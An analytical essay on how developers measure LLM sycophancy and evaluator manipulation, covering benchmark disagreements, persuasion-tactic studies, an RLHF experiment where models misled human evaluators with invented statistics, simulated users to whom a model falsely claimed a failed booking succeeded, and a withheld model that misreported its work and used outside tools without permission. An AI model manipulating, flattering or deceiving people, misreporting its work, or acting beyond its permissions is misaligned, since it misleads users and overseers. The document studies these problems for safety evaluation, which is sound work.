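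Different tests of sycophancy often disagree about which models are most sycophantic. *Syco-bench* runs four tests on the same models, checking whether a model sides with the user in an argument, shifts towards the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related, and *PARROT* (2025) puts their correlations below 0.3. Either sycophancy is not a single trait and the tests capture separate behaviours, or some of the tests do not measure it well.

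*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between the sycophancy rate and the regression rate, two of its measures of how a user's opinion sways a model. Even that correlation may be weak evidence about sycophancy, because more accurate models scored lower on both measures, with correlations with accuracy of −0.73 and −0.80. Accuracy alone could therefore produce a correlation of 0.73 × 0.80, or 0.58, between the two measures.

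In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one test, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT. This is weaker evidence that the tests disagree than it seems, because SycEval covered Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT covered the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's lead on SycEval was also small, since all three models tested scored between 56.7% and 62.5%. In about three quarters of the cases that SycEval counted as sycophantic, the model changed to a correct answer, so a model could score badly by accepting valid corrections.

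Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Of these, 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially about softened criticism and a deferential tone. Of the 70 papers the researchers reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with a user's checkable errors, and only one studied subtle deference to a user's abilities. A developer could therefore use a dozen existing tests and still measure mainly one kind of sycophancy.

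Yang, Zehr and colleagues show what an agreement rule would do during training in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage. The table compares scores after the first stage, fine-tuning on example responses, with scores for the finished model.

| Model | Abandons correct answers under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinions | Protects the user's self-image |
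|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 67.9% | 79.6% → 93.5% | 83.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.7% | 84.8% → 93.5% | 74.5% → 74.0% |
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 42.6% | 91.8% → 91.7% | 76.6% → 74.5% |

A developer that required all three scores to rise would flag only OLMo 3. It would miss Tülu 3, whose rate of agreement with users' opinions rose by nearly nine points while it became better at holding on to correct answers. Averaging the three scores would also hide this change, because Tülu 3's average rises by only one point.

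In the same study, the models were on average about as sycophantic after the first stage of training as at the end, and training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases. So a high score does not show that evaluators' ratings caused the sycophancy, though commercial models may differ from these small ones.

Some rankings hold up across tests. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic of ten models and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower. Anthropic found the same order with its own audit tool. *SWAY* (2026) varied how users phrased their views about personal conflicts. In 11 of 12 phrasings, all three Claude models scored lower than models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The agreement between the five-level framework and Anthropic's tool is stronger evidence than the agreement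 within SWAY, because SWAY's 12 results all come from one method and one set of conflicts.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Two indicators can also disagree because one measures what a model does (propensity) and the other how it affects people (efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues compared the two for Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

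Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus or staking it on an investment plan.

The model always had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. Under one prompt, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. Under the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. An AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming another group. The researchers counted tactics only in the public policy studies, where the judge found at least one in 30.3% of responses under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second.

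The next table shows how many people switched to the side the model or cards favoured, out of those who started on the opposite side.

| Subject | Model told to use tactics | Model given only the goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy, more than tripling the rate of tactics made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes: changing sides, holding a view more strongly, signing a petition or donating. Across all three subjects, instructing the model to use tactics made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, two in health and one in finance. Akbulut and colleagues therefore concluded that how often a model uses the tactics (propensity) does not consistently predict how well they work (efficacy).

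The gap between the first two columns is uncertain. For public policy it is about 4 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise. An unreliable count of tactics would also make a real link look weaker. The AI judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a harder set that two people had labelled.

Some tactics may also offset the effects of others. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The model may also have used more fear and guilt with people who were already resisting.

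Even measures of efficacy can diverge. On policy and health topics, participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and US to commit to some action, but fewer of them strengthened their view. Those figures include people who only read the cards, so the differences may reflect the populations themselves rather than how much the AI influenced them.

### More tactics but no measured gain

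Google faced a disagreement of this kind when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when testers told it to persuade someone and when they only asked it to help the person decide.

Of the 610 people in the UK who took part in the efficacy test, 421 talked to one of two models instructed to persuade them, and 189 read cards. On most measures, both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did, but the difference between the models was not significant. Google DeepMind judged that the results were not near its alert thresholds. It relied mainly on efficacy because its critical level for manipulation concerns large changes in what people believe and do.

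A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equally effective, especially in a small study. Suppose the older model gets 45% of opponents to change sides and the newer one gets 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a developer needs about 390 opponents per model, or about 780 participants per model if half of them start out as opponents. With 421 participants per model, the chance falls to about 54%, and with 421 split evenly between the two models, it falls to about 31%.

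To rule out an important increase, a developer must first decide how large an increase it could tolerate. If the limit is 5 points and the models are in fact equal, the developer needs about 1,220 opponents per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. Google DeepMind's study was much too small for that.

Other measures of the same two models also conflicted. Kowal and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro willing to attempt almost any harmful persuasion when it reasoned only briefly. But *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found it less sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 1.42 rather than 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. That result needs independent confirmation, because the main judge was Gemini 3 Pro itself and the five people who checked a sample of its ratings included Keough and members of his family.

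### Harmless for now, or an earlier sign

One reading of the Gemini results is that the extra tactics were harmless for now, because a tactic that changes nobody's mind does not spread false beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt may even put people off. Google DeepMind largely acted on this reading, although it promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and look for ways to reduce it.

The other reading is that tactics are the earlier sign and the one developers can use in training. A developer can count tactics in every trial version of a model without recruiting hundreds of people, and can train the model to avoid the specific sentences that contain them. An efficacy score shows that people changed their minds, but not what the model should have done differently.

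RLHF gives a further reason to take tactics seriously, even when they have little effect today. Evaluators can only reward false urgency if the model uses it. If it does so often, and this occasionally wins approval for a worse answer, the next round of training will make the tactic more common.

Developers can also count tactics where an efficacy test would be hard to justify. Google DeepMind (2026) is still exploring how to test efficacy ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Developers can use simulated users for these conversations, but the counts are not interchangeable with those from real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found tactics in 64.5% and 22.3% of responses to simulated users under the two prompts, more than twice the rates with people.

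The Gemini results do not establish that a rise in manipulative tactics tends to come before a rise in efficacy. That would require tracking both across several generations of models. But a developer does not need to settle this before training a model to use fewer of these tactics, particularly when they appear in replies meant only to help someone decide.

A low count is much less reassuring, because the eight tactics are mostly forms of emotional and social pressure, and a model may instead win an evaluator's approval with a confident argument and an invented source. Training a model to avoid only the tactics an AI judge recognises could also leave it with the ones the judge misses.

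### Repeating the test that gave the alarm

A developer can reduce false alarms by repeating the test that raised the alarm, with new prompts and new raters, instead of requiring different indicators to agree. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% false alarm rate, and errors in the repeat test are independent of errors in the first, a harmless model has about a 2.5% chance of setting off an alarm that the repeat test confirms, compared with 8.6% under a rule that requires two indicators to agree.

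Repeating the test also catches more of the manipulation that affects only one indicator than requiring two indicators to agree. If that indicator has an 80% chance of raising an alarm on each test, it will raise two in a row 64% of the time, compared with 31% for the two-indicator rule.

Repeating the test will reproduce any mistake built into it, such as a false approval rate that rises only because the model no longer makes crude errors. Once the developer knows that the result is not due to chance, a different indicator is more useful for finding the cause. For Gemini 3 Pro, this would have meant having people check the count of tactics on new conversations, then running an efficacy study large enough to detect a rise that mattered.

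## Whether a laboratory result counts before the behaviour appears in use

A developer might discount a laboratory result, no matter how often researchers repeat it, until the same behaviour appears in ordinary training or with real users. That rule would exclude the most direct evidence of evaluator manipulation so far, an experiment that measured how often evaluators wrongly approved a model's output before and after RLHF. Critics have since found serious faults in how the experiment trained its models.

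### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem. People then judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced it.

The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could look at the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but had only three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

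For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. For the programming task, they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only a few simple tests.

| Training reward | False approval rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
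|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, while overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Each false approval rate comes from about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points on samples of that size, though the programming result depends on only ten evaluators.

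The trained reading model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and argued more consistently than the earlier version, which sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One evaluator wrote four tests for a program and was certain it was correct when it passed them all, but the program passed only 27% of the full set.

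The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers in the reading task from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, correctness improved and the false approval rate rose much less. The main effect therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards, not from this kind of training in general.

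### Stories cut short

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work. In their ICLR Blogposts critique, they report that when they reran the reading task with the second reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the model had chosen B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the likely reason in the code, which cut each text to roughly a tenth of its average length before the model received it. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the text at all. So the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, the reward model could not check the answer, and training could reward little except a convincing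 argument.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to follow.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full text to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which could handle longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

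A version of the critique posted on 1 December 2025 includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to read a long article for every answer. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or reward deception directly. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to avoid this. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people can disagree about where to draw the line between unintended and intended deception.

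The reply is a reasonable defence of using a weak reward model, although even the rushed evaluators in the study could look at the text. It is a much less convincing defence of hiding most of the text from the model being trained. A company whose evaluators are short of time still wants its model to read the whole document, and a model that has read it can earn approval by answering correctly.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also complain that the paper never mentions these limits. That is slightly unfair, because an appendix table lists the reading model's training inputs as a question and answer options, with no text, though most readers would probably take that for shorthand.

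### What the rerun left open

The rerun had no human evaluators, so it could not measure the false approval rate. A model that is right more often may still defend its remaining mistakes more convincingly. Suppose evaluators had accepted 46.7% of the rerun model's wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. Its wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100, so evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 before training and 20 after it, even though they had become more likely to accept any given wrong answer.

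The critics reran only one of the three cases. The best-known figure, a rise of 24.1 points on the reading task, comes from the other reward model. That model had the same fault, so the critics expect the same problem but did not test for it. They did not rerun the programming case either, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs explained most of that result.

One of the critics' own checks complicates their explanation. They put the shortened texts back but kept the new model and the new prompts. Correctness stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original problem, which they define as correctness falling while the reward rises, did not appear. Changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it, so the missing text cannot be the whole cause, although they say in one place that it is. The critics reply, fairly, that a result this easy to remove is unlikely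 to hold for other models. However, wrong answers can become more convincing without correctness falling, and only human evaluators could have shown whether they did.

Neither side disputes that models have an incentive to mislead, and the critics consider the danger plausible, especially with future models. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training on annotator feedback leads models to act on that incentive.

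### Annotators and users

The critics limit their doubts to annotator feedback because they accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading models in real products. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is one example.

Williams and Carroll explained in 2024 why users are easier to exploit than annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal their opinions, moods and weaknesses as they talk, and a model can learn to treat each of them differently. This difference disappears when annotators conduct the conversations themselves, as they do at some companies.

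In their experiments, other language models played the users. In one setting, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and Carroll then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the model began discouraging users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

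Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave little warning of the harmful behaviour. Scores often did not change even when every simulated user was exploitable, and they matched the original model's when only 2% were. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward bad behaviour. The results show what a model can learn from exploitable feedback but not how much real feedback is exploitable. Williams and Carroll relied partly on Wen and colleagues for evidence about real feedback. If annotators are harder to fool than users, and a model had still learned to fool annotators, the danger from training on users' feedback should be greater. Carroll is also one of the critics, and his later work removed much of that support.

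A later study of a different kind also suggests caution in the case of annotator feedback. Yang and colleagues found that all three of their open models gave up correct answers most often before any training in following instructions. In OLMo 3, the rate was 78% at that stage and 68% in the finished model. They also looked for training data that strongly activated the models' internal patterns for sycophancy. For each model, the top four datasets consisted of example responses, not preference comparisons.

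That weakens the case for blaming annotators for all sycophancy, but it does not test RLHF directly. All three models learned from preference comparisons without a separate reward model, so they cannot show how often a reward model amplifies bias in the way Shapira and colleagues describe.

### What a test without context misses

Most laboratory tests of sycophancy start with an empty conversation, whereas a real assistant may have weeks of earlier messages or a stored profile of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a study chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

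The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
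|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |

Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models. If the increase simply adds to its starting rate, it sided with users about 75% of the time once it had a memory profile, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet 4. A developer choosing between the two based on the usual kind of test, without context, would then have picked the more sycophantic model for a product with memory.

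Past conversations added very little sycophancy for two of the models, so the table does not support a general rule that longer conversations make models more sycophantic. But unrelated conversations with no personal details added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so length alone may matter for some models. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused much of their effect.

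Context can therefore make a laboratory result too reassuring as well as too alarming. Developers can also make tests more realistic before a release by including past conversations supplied by consenting users. Jain and colleagues did this with students and only ten conflicts, but a company could do it on a larger scale with people who resemble its customers.

### A million and a half real conversations

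Real conversations show how often a behaviour occurs when nobody has designed a test to bring it out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries and totals.

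The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Usually the model had confirmed what the user already believed, including elaborate theories about being watched or followed, rather than invented anything. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

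Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk also received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. If a company trains on such ratings, the users are evaluators, and this is some of the closest evidence to evaluator manipulation from real use. But it does not show that the model won approval by impairing their judgement. People who want agreement may rate generously whatever the model does, and Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer to an adviser.

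The share of rated conversations with such risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. An alarm that responds to change might well have gone off. But the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had come to trust AI more. In a laboratory, they could have put the same questions to the old and new models.

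A more basic limitation is that measuring a false approval rate requires answers known to be wrong, and a conversation about someone's marriage or neighbours rarely supplies them. The researchers instead counted visible signs of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example because they had acted on it. Other users may have been misled without noticing, or noticed later and never returned to say so.

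Small rating errors also matter more when a behaviour is rare. If the rating model wrongly marked one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would give a rate of about 0.05%, roughly two thirds of the figure for distorted reality. The researchers report that the model's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so errors of this size are still possible.

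A developer can recover some of the missing answers by taking replies that users approved in actual use and giving experts plenty of time to check them. This would give the share of approved replies that are wrong, though only for tasks that experts can check, such as code or questions about a document.

### The sceptics' standard

Some sceptics object mainly to loose experiments rather than to laboratory work itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and described animals in human terms. The paper calls for control conditions, clearly stated hypotheses and evidence that does not rest on anecdotes.

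Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case and show why controls matter. Earlier studies had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a model on harmless statements of unusual taste, and an AI judge still rated 5.9% of its coherent replies as misaligned. Without that comparison, researchers who found a rate of 6% after harmful training could not tell whether the harmful examples had caused it. Gupta and colleagues also rescored one set of replies with different judges and cut-offs, and the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

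Wen and colleagues meet much of this standard. They stated what they expected to find, counted errors over hundreds of answers, kept evaluators from knowing which model they were judging, and included a version trained on correct answers. Their measure also does not depend on the model's intent. These precautions did not reveal the shortened texts, which were found only because other researchers examined the model's answers and the code. Researchers testing whether training teaches a model to mislead should also check that the model could have earned the reward honestly.

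Gupta and colleagues accept that a behaviour can count as harmful before it appears in a product, if there is evidence that it reliably causes harm in conditions that could plausibly arise in use. If the harm is to people, they also ask for human participants. Wen and colleagues had human participants but used implausible training conditions, and the rerun, which used more plausible conditions, had no human participants.

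Results from even a well-designed laboratory study may not carry over to other models. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to mislead without being deliberately trained to.

Tests of finished models have the further problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

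### If developers wait for real use

The usual argument against waiting is that a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They accept that preliminary evidence can justify some precautions, but insist that researchers should not describe it as settled. Repeated exaggeration also makes people more likely to dismiss the next warning.

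Developers have a more specific reason not to wait for evaluator manipulation to appear in use. Most problems become easier to notice as they spread, because users complain. A model that misleads its evaluators gets fewer complaints and higher ratings, which looks the same as progress. By the time someone finds the model's mistakes another way, the developer may have trained several more models on those ratings.

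Real use can show how common a behaviour is and who encounters it, but only a test with known answers can show whether a model's answers deserved the evaluator's approval. Requiring the behaviour to appear in use first would therefore mean relying on the evidence least likely to reveal it. Developers have a better reason to reject a laboratory result if the training differed from their own in some important way.

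The experiment missing from the dispute would cost a large company little. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human evaluation, and each training run by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll took about three days on eight processors. A developer could train a model on full documents with its own annotators' ratings, then ask evaluators to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which is which. If the false approval rate rose on questions the model got wrong both times, the developer could no longer attribute the result to flaws in another team's set-up.

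## How much evidence should change training or a release

Whether a developer should act on a warning sign depends on how likely manipulation is and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *c* be the harm from a false alarm, *m* the harm from missing real manipulation, and *p* the probability of manipulation. Acting does (1 − *p*)*c* harm on average, because it is a mistake only if the model isn't manipulating its evaluators. Doing nothing does *pm* harm on average. The developer should therefore act when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*).

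If missing real manipulation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of manipulation reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that a new model is manipulating its evaluators at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It then sees a sign that is three times as likely in a manipulative model as in a harmless one. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 19, or about 14%, which is enough to act. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the sign would have to be 19 times as likely in a manipulative model to reach it.

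An indicator that flags 80% of manipulative models and 5% of harmless ones is strong evidence, because it is 16 times as likely to flag a manipulative model as a harmless one. Several weak signs can also add up. If the developer initially puts the probability of manipulation at 5%, two independent signs that each triple the odds would raise it to 32%, and three would raise it to 59%. Signs that share a judge or a set of prompts add less because they are not fully independent.

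The starting figure of 5% is the hardest to defend because nobody has measured how often ordinary training teaches models to manipulate their evaluators. A developer who started at 1% would reach only 3% after the same warning sign. Writing the figure down before testing at least stops people from lowering it later to fit a launch date.

### Cheap responses and expensive ones

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Repeating a test or changing a reward may take a few weeks of work, while cancelling a release can waste months of training and send customers to a rival. A 14% chance of manipulation can easily justify repeating a test or changing a reward, but not cancelling a release.

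Suppose cancelling a release loses 50 units of value whether or not the model is manipulative, and releasing a manipulative model loses 100. Cancelling a harmless model and releasing a manipulative one are then each 50 units worse than the right choice, so cancelling is justified only if the model is more than 50% likely to be manipulative. Retraining with a changed reward might lose 5 units but prevent half the harm from a manipulative model, saving 50. Retraining is then justified if that likelihood is above 5/50, or 10%.

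A test is useful only if its result can change what the developer does next. If the probability that a model is manipulative is 14%, releasing it without further tests leads to an average loss of about 13.6 units. Suppose the developer first runs a test that catches 80% of manipulative models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The developer would cancel the release after an alarm, which raises the probability to 72%, and go ahead without one, since the probability then falls to 3%. This reduces the average loss to 10.3 units, so the test is worth running if the loss from running it is less than 3.3 units, about a fifteenth of the loss from cancelling.

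If the starting probability were the original 5%, the same test could not change the decision about cancelling, because even an alarm would raise the probability only to 46%, below the threshold. An alarm could still justify retraining, which requires a probability of only 10%. Google's response plans follow a similar logic and do not by themselves block a release.

### The flattering update of April 2025

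OpenAI faced a decision of this kind with its GPT-4o update and published a detailed account a week after the launch. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that staff had developed and tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. The new thumbs-up reward was only one of these changes.

Testing the changes one at a time had given no warning, as each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up data was therefore a likely contributor but perhaps not the only cause.

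Before launch, the combined model also generally did well on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It did well too in an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". None of the staff who tried this update named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their unease alone, but gave more weight to the users' approval.

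The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some user reports from the meantime. One person told the model that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them.

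OpenAI treated the users' approval as a reason to discount the testers, but it should have counted for very little, because people tend to like a flattering model as much as a good one. If users would approve of 90% of good updates and 95% of flattering ones, their approval multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which makes it a very slight warning sign.

The testers' unease was weak evidence too, but OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for it. If the testers were right, releasing it could expose the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week to a sycophantic model. Even a modest chance of that would have justified building a sycophancy test first.

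This judgement benefits from hindsight. OpenAI did not publish how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of those models, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. A developer can measure this rate by recording testers' doubts before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. After the withdrawal, it promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explain each update's known limitations.

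Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked what score an update needed before OpenAI would release it, and who had approved the April launch.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had started measuring sycophancy, but the card does not specify a score that would have stopped the release.

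OpenAI's later system cards give sycophancy less prominence. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has no section on it. The closest test covers emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, where 98.1% of GPT-5.5's replies followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.5% for the previous model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports on emotional reliance, factual errors and deception, but its sections on health and alignment give no sycophancy score. Such tests could miss a model that agrees with a user's mistaken view of their tax return.

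Anthropic's cards have been more informative on this point, since they report sycophancy scores and what expert testers noticed. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi likewise complains that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain. But more disclosure does not necessarily mean a stricter standard for release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 although its testers had found that the model gave way when users objected. OpenAI had promised to block its own launches over that sort of qualitative signal.

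No major developer appears to have publicly delayed a release because of sycophancy. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but cancelled in late September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

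The first of these faults is close to evaluator manipulation, because a model that falsely reports finishing a task can get approval for work it didn't do. OpenAI's promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch therefore seems to have had some effect.

Outsiders cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gives to warning signs when it decides whether to release a model. OpenAI said a new model it held back "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but it had not published a bar. In April it had released GPT-5.5, which did better than the previous model on some measures of deception and worse on others. OpenAI suspected that an apparent increase in made-up facts came partly from the way it removes personal details from test conversations. Both decisions may have been right, but without a published threshold nobody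 outside the company can check whether it applied the same standard to both.

The cancellation may also have been a smaller setback than it first seemed. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. A developer with another model nearly ready loses weeks rather than a year by cancelling a release, so it should require less evidence to do so.

### Removing or reweighting a reward

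A developer can drop a reward it suspects. This is quick and easy to explain, but it also discards any useful signal the reward provided. OpenAI points out, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Dropping user feedback also does not remove any sycophancy that comes from other sources, such as the example responses that Yang and colleagues identified.

Reweighting feedback keeps the information but limits its influence. In its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. That should help when users later discover they were badly advised, but it will help less when they never find out, because someone who has been misled may stay satisfied for years.

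The right weight can also be hard to find, because a small change can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing reply 0.3 points below a correction, and user feedback scores it 0.4 points above. If feedback has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the agreeing reply's overall advantage is 0.4*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*), or 0.7*w* − 0.3. Training makes the model more agreeable only when *w* is above about 43%.

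The table applies the formula that Shapira and colleagues used, with a model that agreed 20% of the time before training and a fairly strong push towards high scores (β = 5).

| Weight on user feedback | Advantage of the agreeing reply | How often the model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.09 | 14% |
| 43% | 0 | 20% |
| 60% | +0.12 | 31% |

This may be roughly what happened in April 2025, when several changes that each seemed harmless together caused a problem. It also means that a developer should test the final combination of rewards, whatever it has learned about each reward separately.

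### Training against the indicator

The most direct response is to use the indicator as a reward signal in training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 by scoring replies for sycophancy and training the model to lower the score. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo had argued to Fortune, as quoted by Georgetown Law, that fixing sycophancy properly would take substantial changes to training, and OpenAI's was one such change.

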